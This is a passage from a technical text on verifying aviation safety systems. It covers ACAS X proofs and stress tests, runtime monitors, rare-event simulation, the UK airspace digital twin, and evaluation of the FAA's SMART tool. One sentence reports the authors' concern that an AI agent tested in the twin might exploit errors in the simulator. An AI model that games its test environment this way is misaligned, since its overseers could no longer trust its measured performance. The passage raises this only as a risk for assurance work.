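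Calculating the worst case gives the same three miles. When the second aircraft starts, the leader has nine miles left, which it covers in six minutes at 90 knots. In that time the second aircraft flies 12 miles at 120 knots, so it is three miles from the runway when the leader arrives. If the leader flew at 80 knots, which is outside the model's range, the gap would shrink to 1.5 miles.

The verification took place while the concept was still in development, and its findings led to recommendations for the designers. Changing a rule is much cheaper at that stage than after flight trials and training have begun.

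### How optimisation produced ACAS X

Researchers have tested few machine-computed rules in aviation as thoroughly as those of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its predecessor, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), uses rules engineers wrote by hand. TCAS projects each aircraft's path as a straight line and advises the pilot to climb or descend if the two aircraft will come too close.

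Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite estimates that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and the pilots follow the advice. But TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic, and engineers find it hard to predict the effects of changing a rule.

The designers of ACAS X described the possible events and their costs instead, and an optimisation program calculated the best advice for each situation. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, the method is as follows:

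1. Describe a situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
2. For each possible piece of advice, estimate the probability of every situation that could follow. The estimate allows for random movements by the other aircraft and for slow reactions by the pilot.
3. Set a large cost for a near collision and smaller costs for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it.
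4. Start with the final moment before the aircraft meet and work backwards, calculating the expected cost of each piece of advice in each situation.
5. Store the costs in a table. In flight, the system averages them over the positions that its sensors consider likely and chooses the advice with the lowest cost.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to a near collision and 10 points to an instruction to climb. If the chance of a near collision is 2% without advice and 0.5% with a climb, the expected penalties are 20 and 15, so the system advises a climb. If the chances are 0.8% and 0.3%, the expected penalties are 8 and 13, so it gives no advice. In the second case, the system accepts a slightly higher risk to avoid an alert that would usually be unnecessary.

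The designers' choice of costs therefore affects safety, as it does in the flow planning scores discussed earlier. The team spent 15 months adjusting the system and simulating the results. Fewer unnecessary alerts may also improve safety indirectly, because studies cited by The Air Current indicate that pilots who receive fewer of them are more likely to follow advice.

### What the tests of ACAS X found

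Developers began with simulated encounters between two aircraft. They took nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, fitted a statistical model to it, and used the model to generate random encounters. A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives these results, with the name of each set of encounters in brackets:

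| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters (LLCEM) | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters (SAVAL) | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters (SA01) | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Aircraft receiving advice (TRAMS) | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals of advice (TRAMS) | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

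ACAS Xa was better on every measure, but averages can hide situations in which the new system is worse. The other methods looked for such situations, each under different assumptions:

| Method | Situations examined | Other aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-system proof | All 648.6 billion combinations in the table | Fly straight, with no collision avoidance system | React at once or after 3 seconds |
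| Adaptive stress testing | 100 two-aircraft and 100 three-aircraft starting positions | May turn, climb or descend, and have the same system | React after exactly 5 seconds, or 3 for later advice |
| Scripted flight tests | 279 encounters | Fly agreed paths | Real |
| Operational evaluation | Nine months of flights across the United States | Ordinary traffic | Real |

**Hybrid-system proof.** In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) calculated a *safe region* for each piece of advice ACAS X gives. If the other aircraft is in that region and the pilot follows the advice, no near collision can occur within the model. They did not try to prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision, because no system can when two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other.

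They proved this with a program called KeYmaera and then compared the regions with the table. The proof already covered all possible future paths, so each comparison needed only a simple calculation.

With a three-second reaction time, the table's advice failed the test in 15.2 billion combinations, or 2.3%, even though other advice would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% includes situations that no advice could resolve. The 2.3% is not the system's failure rate in real encounters, because the table gives rare and common situations equal space and the real system can often correct its first advice a few seconds later.

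In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, was descending at the same rate. They were closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. Without advice, the descending aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet below the climbing one after about 22 seconds.

The table's advice to the climbing pilot was to stop climbing. Her aircraft would have levelled off after climbing another 155 feet. By the time they met, the other aircraft would have descended 1,111 feet and been 66 feet below her. The advice would have created a near collision between two aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other.

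Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the problem to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to correct it. The developers had independently found the same kind of behaviour in simulation. The proof added a complete list, under the model's assumptions, of the table entries with such faults.

Many of the counterexamples were false alarms, because the model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever. When the researchers later allowed one follow-up instruction, between about 30 million and 900 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. The researchers turned some of these into test encounters for the developers.

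**Adaptive stress testing.** Random simulation wastes most of its computing time on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing uses the same tree search as Regulation Zero 2, but rewards it for finding a near collision. If the search finds none, the reward decreases as the minimum distance between the aircraft increases. Unlikely movements also lower the reward, so the search favours the most likely ways for a near collision to happen.

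The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. For two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk.

Several failures involved movements that the hybrid model excluded. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were reacting, so one pilot began her instructed climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, each pair exchanged messages about which should climb and which should descend, but all three aircraft received contradictory messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault, but the search found it without being directed to it.

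A second version of the search ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and looked for cases in which only one of them failed. It started from 2,700 positions and found 28 paths with a near collision under ACAS X but not TCAS, and 39 with one under TCAS but not ACAS X. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X waits longer before giving advice. The delay avoids unnecessary alerts, but it leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. A developer could make the system act earlier, but it would then give more alerts in ordinary encounters.

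Katz and colleagues report that the scripted flight tests revealed several performance problems and showed how pilots felt about the alerts. The data also helped engineers correct the simulation tools. The nine-month evaluation then showed that the developers needed to change the logic for warning pilots of nearby traffic and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft. The proof and the stress tests could not have found the tracking problems that noisy sensors cause, because both assumed noiseless measurements.

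The proof and the first stress tests used version 13 of the table, while the side-by-side search used version 15. Each new version of the table requires a new comparison, but the safe regions remain valid because they don't depend on the table.

### Where ACAS X stands now

The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's successor in September 2018, and the FAA's technical standard for the equipment took effect in February 2020. In September 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reported that the FAA had received no applications to certify equipment under that standard. European rules still required TCAS at the time.

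The European Commission opened European airspace to ACAS Xa in 2025. According to FlightGlobal, it works alongside TCAS and gives pilots a familiar display. Interest grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025. About a year later, FlightGlobal reported that a bill requiring the FAA to plan for widespread adoption had not yet become law.

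The FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, told investigators that a prototype of the helicopter version would have warned the helicopter's crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision. But neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued the airliner's pilots a climb or descend advisory, because both suppress these advisories close to the ground. Jeannin and colleagues examined only the main table and left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground, so their proof does not cover this case.

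### Verifying neural networks

The ACAS X tables are large, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. A network might give different advice from the table in some situations, and testing could miss those situations. The networks for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, were among the first subjects of *neural-network verification*.

A typical property to verify is that the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input, so a verifier can analyse each combination of these two cases with ordinary linear equations. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so verifiers have to eliminate large groups of them at once.

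The ACAS Xu networks are still a common benchmark for tools that verify neural networks. Newer methods can combine network verification with a hybrid-system proof, so that the result covers the aircraft's movement over unlimited time rather than a single piece of advice. Verification still becomes much harder as networks grow. For a system that proposes operational changes, checking each proposal will usually be easier than verifying the network that produced it.

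### Monitors and fallbacks

A *runtime monitor* checks a system's outputs during operation and replaces an unacceptable one with the result of a simpler rule. Jeannin and colleagues suggested one for ACAS X that would check each piece of advice against the safe regions and replace any that failed with advice that passed. They also considered adding the safe regions to the optimisation or to the adjustments made in flight. Of the three options, the monitor gives the clearest guarantee, but it adds another component to the aircraft's equipment.

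For the reroute software, the rule check can serve as the monitor. When it rejects a proposal, the fallback might be to keep the original route and hold the flight on the ground. The monitor can also test the assumptions behind a proof. In NASA's airport procedure, it could measure the leader's speed and keep the next aircraft waiting if the leader flew slower than 90 knots.

The fallback has to be safe too. Holding one flight on the ground is harmless, but if a data failure caused the monitor to reject 30 reroutes at once, the held flights could overload West an hour later. An aircraft already in the air may fly into a storm if it keeps its original route. The monitor therefore has to act while a safe alternative still exists, and the safety panel has to analyse what happens when the monitor rejects many proposals at once.

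People also need to know when a monitor has stopped working. Maggard describes a 2006 collision over Brazil in which the pilots of one aircraft had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, and neither aircraft received a warning. The FAA later gave more weight to failures that trigger no alert, and it classes a missing or incorrect instruction from ACAS Xa as a hazardous failure.

### The main objection to proofs

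A proof covers only the model and the stated property, and accidents may come from whatever the analysts left out. For example, Dhodapkar and colleagues recently proved that no sector ever admits two conflicting flight plans in their system, where aircraft negotiate entry to a sector among themselves. The proof holds even if messages arrive late or get lost.

But the guarantee about admitting plans did not prevent near collisions in their simulations, with either artificial or recorded traffic. With 160 aircraft in artificial traffic, there were 40 near collisions when they divided the airspace into a 2 × 2 grid and 8 with a 16 × 16 grid. In traffic recorded around New York's JFK airport, they attribute near collisions to aircraft in neighbouring sectors, which the guarantee does not cover, and they give conflicting accounts of which grid was safest.

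One reply from supporters of formal verification is to widen the model to cover more behaviour. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could move, and treats the encounter as a game in which that aircraft has more freedom. A wider model makes the guarantee more useful but the proof harder. Good advice may also fail the check, because the model allows for behaviour that hardly ever occurs.

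Another reply is that testing relies on assumptions too. The stress tests of ACAS X assumed perfect sensors and fixed reaction times, and they covered far fewer situations than the proof. A formal model at least requires analysts to write their assumptions down, so that others can question them or a monitor can check them. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), for instance, states that the ACAS X models are safe under certain assumptions, including one about the pilot's reaction time. It also uses one of these models to study how to change a verified system without losing its proof, which could make broader models less work to produce.

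These replies are convincing for rules about the order of steps, such as how managers accept reroutes or how aircraft join an approach. Analysts can include nearly everything relevant in models of these rules, and the faults often depend on rare sequences that tests would miss. The replies are weaker for capacity. A proof that East never receives more than ten aircraft can't show that a controller can handle ten on a stormy afternoon.

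## Testing in simulation and testing the simulator

A proof can show that East never receives more than ten aircraft, but not how much delay the reroutes would save or how they would affect the sectors after East. Planners can estimate both with *fast-time simulation*, a computer simulation of traffic that runs faster than real time and without human participants. The estimates are only as good as the simulator, so analysts have to test the simulator too.

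### What fast-time simulation computes

A run starts with a list of flights, their planned routes and levels, the sector boundaries and the weather. The program then repeats these steps until the simulated period ends:

1. Move each aircraft forward by a few seconds, using its speed, its rate of climb or descent, and the wind.
2. Look ahead for aircraft that will come too close.
3. Choose instructions to keep them apart, using a set of rules that stands in for the controller.
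4. Count the aircraft in each sector, measure the distances between them, and record the results.

The flow planning models described earlier skip most of this and calculate only the time at which each flight enters each sector. A full simulation takes longer. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of about 10 times real time for all the high-altitude airspace around London, 50 times for a single sector, and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. At those speeds, simulating a day of traffic takes about 2.4 hours for the whole area or 29 minutes for one sector.

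The simulated controller is a likely source of error. If its rules never miss a conflict, a crowded sector will look safer than it is. Pepper and colleagues hope to use AI agents that control routine traffic about as well as people do. Planners could then quickly try many procedures and airspace designs and discard the poor ones before paying for trials with human controllers.

### Building the test

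Suppose the centre wants to know whether its reroute software reduces delay without overloading East or the sectors beyond it. The days it simulates determine what the result applies to. If 30 days a year have storms, a random sample of 40 days will typically contain only three or four storm days. Analysts could instead pick 20 storm days and 20 ordinary days, report the two groups separately, and give the storm group a weight of 8% in the yearly average.

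Each test day needs both the forecast available when the software made its proposals and the weather the aircraft then met. If the software could read the actual weather, the test would measure its performance with a perfect forecast. In Pepper and colleagues' simulator, agents can obtain the forecast wind but not the wind that moves the aircraft.

Analysts also add disturbances, such as late departures, missing staff or a radio failure, and rerun each day with different random events. Pepper and colleagues include a simple model of a pilot who can respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

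The simulator must also run the same days without the software as a baseline. This baseline should include the restrictions and reroutes that managers would have used anyway, or the software will get credit for savings that people already achieve. Both runs should use the same random events. Suppose the average delay on a given day has a standard deviation of 3 minutes across runs. With separate random events, the difference between the two runs has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18. If sharing the events gives the runs a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 1.8. Measuring the saving with a standard error of 0.1 minutes then takes 180 pairs of runs instead of 1,800.

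Finally, analysts should set some scenarios aside before development starts and use them only on the finished software. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) suggests withholding certain sectors or periods of time. Withholding whole days is safer than withholding single hours, because the same storm can affect neighbouring hours. If developers adjust the software after seeing the results, the next version needs new scenarios.

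### Comparing the results

Suppose the simulation gives these averages:

| Output | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delay per flight (minutes) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Quarter-hours over capacity in West, per day | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Quarter-hours over capacity in East, per day | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Conflicts in East, per day | 60 | 72 |
| Losses of separation in all runs | 0 | 0 |

Delay falls by 15%, and the two sectors together have fewer overloads. But overloads in East more than double, so the software fails the requirement that overloads not become more frequent in any sector.

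A conflict means that two aircraft will break the separation minimum unless someone acts, while a loss of separation means that they have broken it. The number of conflicts is a rough measure of the controller's work, and East's controller would have 20% more conflicts to resolve. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence of safety because the simulated controller may be unrealistically good and there may be too few runs for a rare event to appear.

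Keane and colleagues list further outputs, including fuel burn, compliance with agreements about handing aircraft to the next sector, and whether aircraft would stay apart if they received no more instructions. They estimate fuel burn with a performance model because they have no records of the fuel each flight actually used.

### How many runs a rare event needs

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each run and analysts make *n* independent runs. They can expect *np* events, and if *p* is small, the standard deviation of that number is about √(*np*). The relative standard error is therefore

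√(*np*) / *np* = 1 / √(*np*)

For a relative error of 10%, *np* has to be 100, so if *p* is 10⁻⁶, *n* has to be 100 million runs. A run that covers one hour in one sector at 50 times real time takes 72 seconds. All the runs would take about 228 years on one processor, or 83 days on 1,000 processors.

A less precise estimate needs fewer runs, about 11 million for a probability of 10⁻⁶ and an error of 30%. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁶, analysts need about 3 million runs without an event, by the same calculation as for accident-free flying. But for ICAO's target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, an error of 10% would need 20 billion simulated flight hours. Analysts therefore use methods that devote most of the computing time to runs likely to end badly.

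### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, analysts make the causes of an event more common in the simulation and then correct the result. Suppose a near collision occurs when the controller overlooks a conflict and the automatic alert also fails. Each failure happens in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, so both happen in one run in a million.

1. Raise the probability of each failure to one half. Both now occur in a quarter of the runs.
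2. Give each near collision a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated one. Here the weight is (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs. With 300 runs and 75 near collisions, the estimate is 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 300 = 10⁻⁶.

The relative standard error is 10%, as with 100 million ordinary runs.

The method depends on the analysts knowing the causes. Suppose a misheard instruction can also cause a near collision by itself, in two runs per million, so that the true probability is 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the analysts did not make misheard instructions more common, there is only a 0.06% chance that any of the 300 runs will contain a near collision caused this way. The estimate from a single use of the method will therefore almost certainly be about a third of the true value, and the results will give no sign of the error. The method is still mathematically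 unbiased, because a very rare set of runs would give a huge overestimate.

### Splitting

*Splitting* requires less knowledge of the causes. It divides the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely. For a collision, the stages could be two aircraft coming within 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 miles of each other, and then colliding. If a run has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of the six stages, the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁶.

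1. Start 5,400 runs, and save the state of each one that reaches the 10-mile stage. About 540 will.
2. Make ten copies of each saved state and continue them with different random events.
3. Save the runs that reach 5 miles, copy them, and repeat for the remaining stages.
4. Multiply the six fractions of runs that succeeded.

If every saved state has the same chance of reaching the next stage, 32,400 partial runs give a relative error of 10%. In practice the error is larger, because some states are more dangerous than others and many copies share the same history.

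Splitting usually leaves the simulator's code unchanged. *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (2013) points out this advantage over importance sampling for models of epidemics. Analysts still have to choose the number of copies. With 20 copies instead of ten, the number of runs would double at every stage and reach 32 times the original number by the sixth. With five, it would halve each time and leave only about 170 runs. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes this choice as a balance between too much variance and exponentially growing effort.

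Analysts also need a good measure of how close a run is to the event. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, prove that the amount of computation and the variance both depend on this measure. The current distance between aircraft, for example, is a poor choice because it ranks two aircraft flying side by side six miles apart as more dangerous than two flying head-on ten miles apart. The predicted closest distance would rank them correctly.

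Henk Blom and colleagues have applied splitting to collision risk in proposed air traffic concepts, including one in which aircraft keep themselves apart. *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability* (Blom, Ma and Bakker, 2018) describes an earlier model with 490 discrete states and 28 continuous dimensions. The discrete states are conditions such as working or failed equipment, and the continuous dimensions cover quantities such as position and speed. The model required a very large number of simulated copies to prevent *particle depletion*, in which nearly all surviving copies descend from a few original runs.

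Depletion can hide an important cause of collisions. Suppose most collisions follow a navigation failure that occurs in one run in 10,000. There is a 58% chance that none of the first 5,400 runs contains that failure, and later copying can't restore it. Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, address this by combining the two methods. They group the discrete states and use importance sampling for the rare switches between groups, so every group is represented before splitting follows the aircraft towards a collision. In the navigation example, analysts could introduce the failure in half the runs and multiply the weight of those runs by 1/5,000.

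Discarding failed attempts causes the opposite bias. An attempt fails when no run reaches the next stage, which gives an estimate of zero, and the analyst then starts again. Suppose half of all attempts fail and the others give an average estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct estimate is 10⁻⁶, but an analyst who discards the zeros will report twice that.

Analysts can look for these problems by repeating the whole procedure, changing the stages, and comparing the results with ordinary simulation for a more common event. However, these checks test only the calculation. In the importance sampling example, if bad radar data caused half of the overlooked conflicts and disabled the alert at the same time, the true probability would be 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the estimate, but the reported error would still be 10%.

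Rare-event estimates could also help planners set capacity. The thesis *Reach Probability Estimation of Rare Events in Stochastic Hybrid Systems* treats the capacity of a traffic concept as the amount of traffic it can handle while keeping the probability of dangerous events low enough. This approach would connect the number of aircraft in a sector directly to risk, but only if the model represented controllers' mistakes realistically.

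### A digital twin of UK airspace

A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular airspace, built from its data and compared with its real traffic or fed by it. Pepper and colleagues' simulator is one example. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built it mainly to train and test AI agents for air traffic control.

The twin covers the London Area Control Centre's airspace, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. The airspace has 32 basic sectors, which staff combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The team has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including the controllers' instructions and radar positions about every six seconds.

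In a typical test, the user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. An aircraft that enters a simulated sector stays simulated until it leaves the airspace. This gives the test realistic surroundings, but replayed aircraft can't respond to the change. If a simulated reroute sends an extra flight into a replayed sector, the traffic there will still follow its recorded paths. To measure the effects beyond East, an analyst would have to simulate those sectors as well.

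The twin calculates climbs and descents from a balance of forces. In simplified form, leaving out corrections for temperature and changing speed, this is:

rate of descent = (drag − thrust) × speed / weight

An aircraft with a mass of 60 tonnes, flying at 200 metres per second with 30,000 newtons more drag than thrust, descends at about 10 metres per second, or 2,000 feet per minute. If it were 10% heavier, it would descend at about 1,820 feet per minute. Controllers usually don't know the weight, so they can't tell which rate to expect.

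BADA, Eurocontrol's performance model, gives one predicted path for each type of aircraft. The Bluebird team replaced BADA's drag and airspeed curves with average curves from past flights, plus a few standard variations with random weights. Each draw of the weights produces one plausible descent, and many draws show the range of descents a controller might face. For climbs, the team adjusted thrust instead of drag.

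### The assurance framework

Keane and colleagues set out how to judge whether the twin is good enough, using an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a main claim to smaller claims and to evidence for each. The main claim is that the twin of en route airspace and of NATS's basic training course has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". *Accuracy* is how closely results match the real data, and *fidelity* is how realistically the twin represents the airspace, including whether anything important is missing.

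Eleven claims support the main one, in four groups:

| Part of the twin | What the team compares it with | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The real world | The data are relevant and detailed enough; they are correct and usable |
| Virtual environment | The prepared data | It represents the data properly; replayed flights match the records; artificial scenarios are realistic |
| Flight predictor | Replayed flights and training college records | It reproduces the college's simulator; its average predictions match real flights; its range of predictions matches the real range |
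| Use with AI agents | Tests of the connection and the performance of controllers | Data pass between twin and agent correctly; the team can score the agents; the agents can explain their plans |

This order helps the team find the source of an error. For example, the operational system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then start descending too early, and the team could blame the predictor for an error in the data. The team finds such cases by measuring on radar how long the pilot waited before descending.

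Each piece of evidence comes with its assumptions and the reasons for them. For instance, to support a claim about descending Boeing 737-800s, the team compares simulated and real airspeeds, assumes that airspeed is relevant, and explains that it affects how far the aircraft travels. A critic can then dispute the assumption without repeating the measurement.

Keane and colleagues measure each prediction's error along the flight path, across it and vertically. Because errors grow with time, they reset the simulated aircraft to its true position every six seconds or at each new instruction. To assess the range of predictions, they propose checking whether an interval that should contain 95% of real values does so.

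### What the tests of the twin found

Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with real traffic from the week beginning 1 July 2019. For descending 737-800s, the average error in vertical speed was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. The error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, compared with 23.0. If a vertical error of 566 feet per minute persisted, the predicted altitude would be off by 1,000 feet, the separation minimum, after about 106 seconds. With BADA's error, this would take about a minute.

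This comparison shows a clear improvement for the most common aircraft type in what Pepper and colleagues consider the hardest phase of flight to model. But the week falls within July to September 2019, the period the training data came from, so the comparison doesn't test how well the predictor would work in winter or after several years of changes in traffic.

To test the range of predictions, the team compared simulated descents with real ones that it had kept out of training. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.158. This means that at some elapsed time, the share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by about 16 percentage points between the simulated and real groups. The *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far the simulated times would have to move on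 average to match the real distribution, was 31.8 seconds.

Keane and colleagues set no threshold for failure, so it is unclear whether these results are good enough. They say a suitable threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data, and they currently rely on visual similarity and improvement over earlier versions. That is reasonable during development, but before using the twin to approve a change, a provider would need a threshold based on the decision it has to make.

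The training exercises had clearer limits on acceptable error. The team repeated 31 exercises from the NATS course, using the instructions that trainees had given in 32 runs of each, and compared the aircraft's positions with the college's records. Instructors suggested that average errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would have little effect on the conflicts in an exercise. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits. Because an average can hide a large error for one aircraft, Keane and colleagues also propose looking at the largest error on each flight.

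### What the twin leaves out

Keane and colleagues state that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin, even for training and testing AI agents. The framework lists the evidence they still need, and the two papers describe several gaps that would matter for testing an operational change:

- The twin can't simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, so it would miss one common effect of an overloaded sector.
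- It represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form.
- Users have to set up emergencies, such as radio failures, by hand.
- The predictor knows how a type of aircraft usually performs but doesn't adjust to the individual aircraft on radar.
- With live traffic the twin has to use forecast winds, while its historical tests used more accurate winds reconstructed afterwards.

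The assurance case also treats the twin separately from the agents that use it. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that this may be insufficient, because the combination could behave in ways that tests of each part would not reveal. For example, an agent might exploit errors in the simulator. For operational use, they would add a safety argument, stricter limits and a deliberate search for failures.

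### Ordinary traffic and changed traffic

A simulator must reproduce past traffic accurately, but doing so doesn't show that it can predict the effects of a change. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called the agency's digital twin "a time machine" that can show how traffic flew on any day in the last 20 years, according to AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling* (2026). A replay shows where the conflicts were, but not what would have happened if three of West's flights had gone through East.

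A digital twin's overall accuracy score can hide failure on the flights that the software reroutes. If the region has 4,000 flights a day and the software reroutes 60 of them, a twin that predicted every rerouted flight wrongly and every other flight correctly would still be 98.5% accurate.

How well a twin's accuracy carries over depends on what it has to predict. The physics of flight is the same on a new route, so predictions that rely on it should remain fairly good. Controllers' decisions are harder to predict, especially in a sector busier than any in the records. Airlines may also change their flight plans in response to the operational change.

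Fitting a predictor to local data can make it less reliable after a change. Pepper and colleagues note that descents vary mainly because of airspace and airline procedures. Their predictor beats BADA partly because it was fitted to flights that followed the local procedures. If a new airspace design moved the point at which aircraft begin their descent, the corrections it learned from those flights could make its predictions worse until the team retrained it.

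Analysts can test for this with changes that have already happened. If a military closure once sent extra flights through East, they can fit the simulator using only data from before the closure, predict the closure's effects, and compare the prediction with the records. Several such tests would give better evidence than tests on many more ordinary days. They can't cover a change unlike any in the past, so the centre would need to test that kind of change in trials with controllers and introduce it cautiously.

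Keane and colleagues propose defining the range of conditions that a simulator's data cover and alerting agents when live traffic falls outside it. For a new reroute, analysts could also check whether the data cover combinations of conditions, such as the storms with extra traffic missing from the records in the earlier example.

If nobody has measured an important quantity, analysts can vary its assumed value to see whether the decision changes. Suppose the reroutes remain worthwhile if East's controllers take up to 20% longer to resolve each conflict, but not if they take 30% longer. The next step is to measure how much longer real controllers take.

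### What "96%" could mean

On 28 May 2026, Bedford told an airline conference that three companies competing to build SMART had each produced a digital twin of US airspace. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes him as saying that all three represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". Air Space Intelligence won the contract in June over Thales and Palantir. CAPA's report does not give what the 96% measures, how far ahead the predictions looked, or the test conditions.

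In statistics, a confidence level describes how often a method produces a range that contains the true value, and it isn't a percentage of correct predictions. Bedford may have used the term loosely. The figure could have several meanings, with very different consequences:

| Possible meaning | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| The twin predicts 96% of routes correctly | 2,200 wrong routes among 55,000 flights |
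| Predicted sector counts are within 4% on average | An average error of less than one aircraft in a sector with 19 |
| Predicted flying times are within 4% on average | An average error of about 5 minutes on a two-hour flight |
| 96% of actual values fall within the predicted range | Ranges too wide to be useful |

The 55,000 flights and the limit of 19 aircraft are Bedford's own figures, as reported by AIN. Predictions that are off by less than one aircraft per sector might be acceptable for planning traffic flows, but predictions that are off by five minutes would be useless for keeping aircraft separated, because a jet at 450 knots covers 37.5 nautical miles in that time.

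How far ahead a twin predicts matters as much as which quantity it predicts. Bedford said that controllers can see 18 minutes ahead with their present tools, and that he would like the FAA to find congestion in airline schedules three months in advance. He told CAPA (2026) at the same conference that SMART was a tool for advance planning that would examine the autumn schedules. The FAA later said SMART would help staff plan "hours, days and even weeks ahead", FedScoop reported. No one can forecast the position of a thunderstorm three months ahead, so a twin can at best estimate how often storms will disrupt a schedule. A score from replaying past days with the actual weather would not apply to any of these horizons.

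An average can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter most. If severe storms affect 15 days a year, a twin that was wrong on all 15 and right on the other 350 would be 96% accurate. Bedford described such a case at a congressional hearing on 1 December, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. Bedford said SMART's weather predictions could have helped planners find other routes. To test that claim, analysts could give SMART only the data available before the storm and compare its forecast with what happened.

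A more informative statement would be that, on days withheld from its developers, the twin predicted 96% of quarter-hour sector counts to within two aircraft, two hours ahead. The statement would also give separate figures for storm days and for periods when a closure or reroute had changed the usual traffic.

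## Testing with controllers and relying on their review

Fast-time simulation can predict that reroutes would give East's controller 20% more conflicts to resolve, but not how well a person would cope with them. To find out, planners ask controllers to work the simulated traffic. In operation, controllers and traffic managers also review each proposal and accept or refuse it. Controllers' good performance in simulation is weak evidence that reviewers will catch bad proposals. For example, East's controllers may handle the rerouted traffic comfortably while the managers who approve the reroutes miss one bad proposal among fifty good ones.

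### Designing a human-in-the-loop simulation

In a *human-in-the-loop simulation*, controllers direct simulated traffic in real time, usually at consoles similar to their own. Assistants called pseudo-pilots answer the radio calls and fly the aircraft, so controllers must spend time talking and waiting for replies.

The centre would have the same controllers work East with and without the reroutes. A third condition can show what causes any benefit. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a European trial in which eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, used three sets of tools over three days. One set only detected conflicts, another added advice from AI trained on controllers' decisions, and the last added advice based on expert judgment. If both kinds of advice help equally, the benefit comes from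 having advice at all, not from the AI.

Controllers improve with practice, so the order of the conditions has to vary. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) tested three displays of conflict advice with 21 experienced and student controllers. They balanced the order of displays and scenarios across participants, and used the first scenario with each display as a warm-up.

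For the reroutes, the centre could measure:

- *performance*: losses of separation, the time taken to resolve each conflict, and the number of instructions;
- *workload*: the controller's own ratings at regular intervals;
- *situational awareness*: answers to questions about where aircraft are and what they will do next;
- *practicability*: observers' notes and a discussion after each run.

Controllers' stated preferences can differ from their measured reactions. In Hurter and colleagues' trial, experienced controllers said they preferred the simplest display, but their brain activity suggested a more favourable immediate reaction to the most detailed one. That difference was not statistically significant, and the simplest display was also the most familiar.

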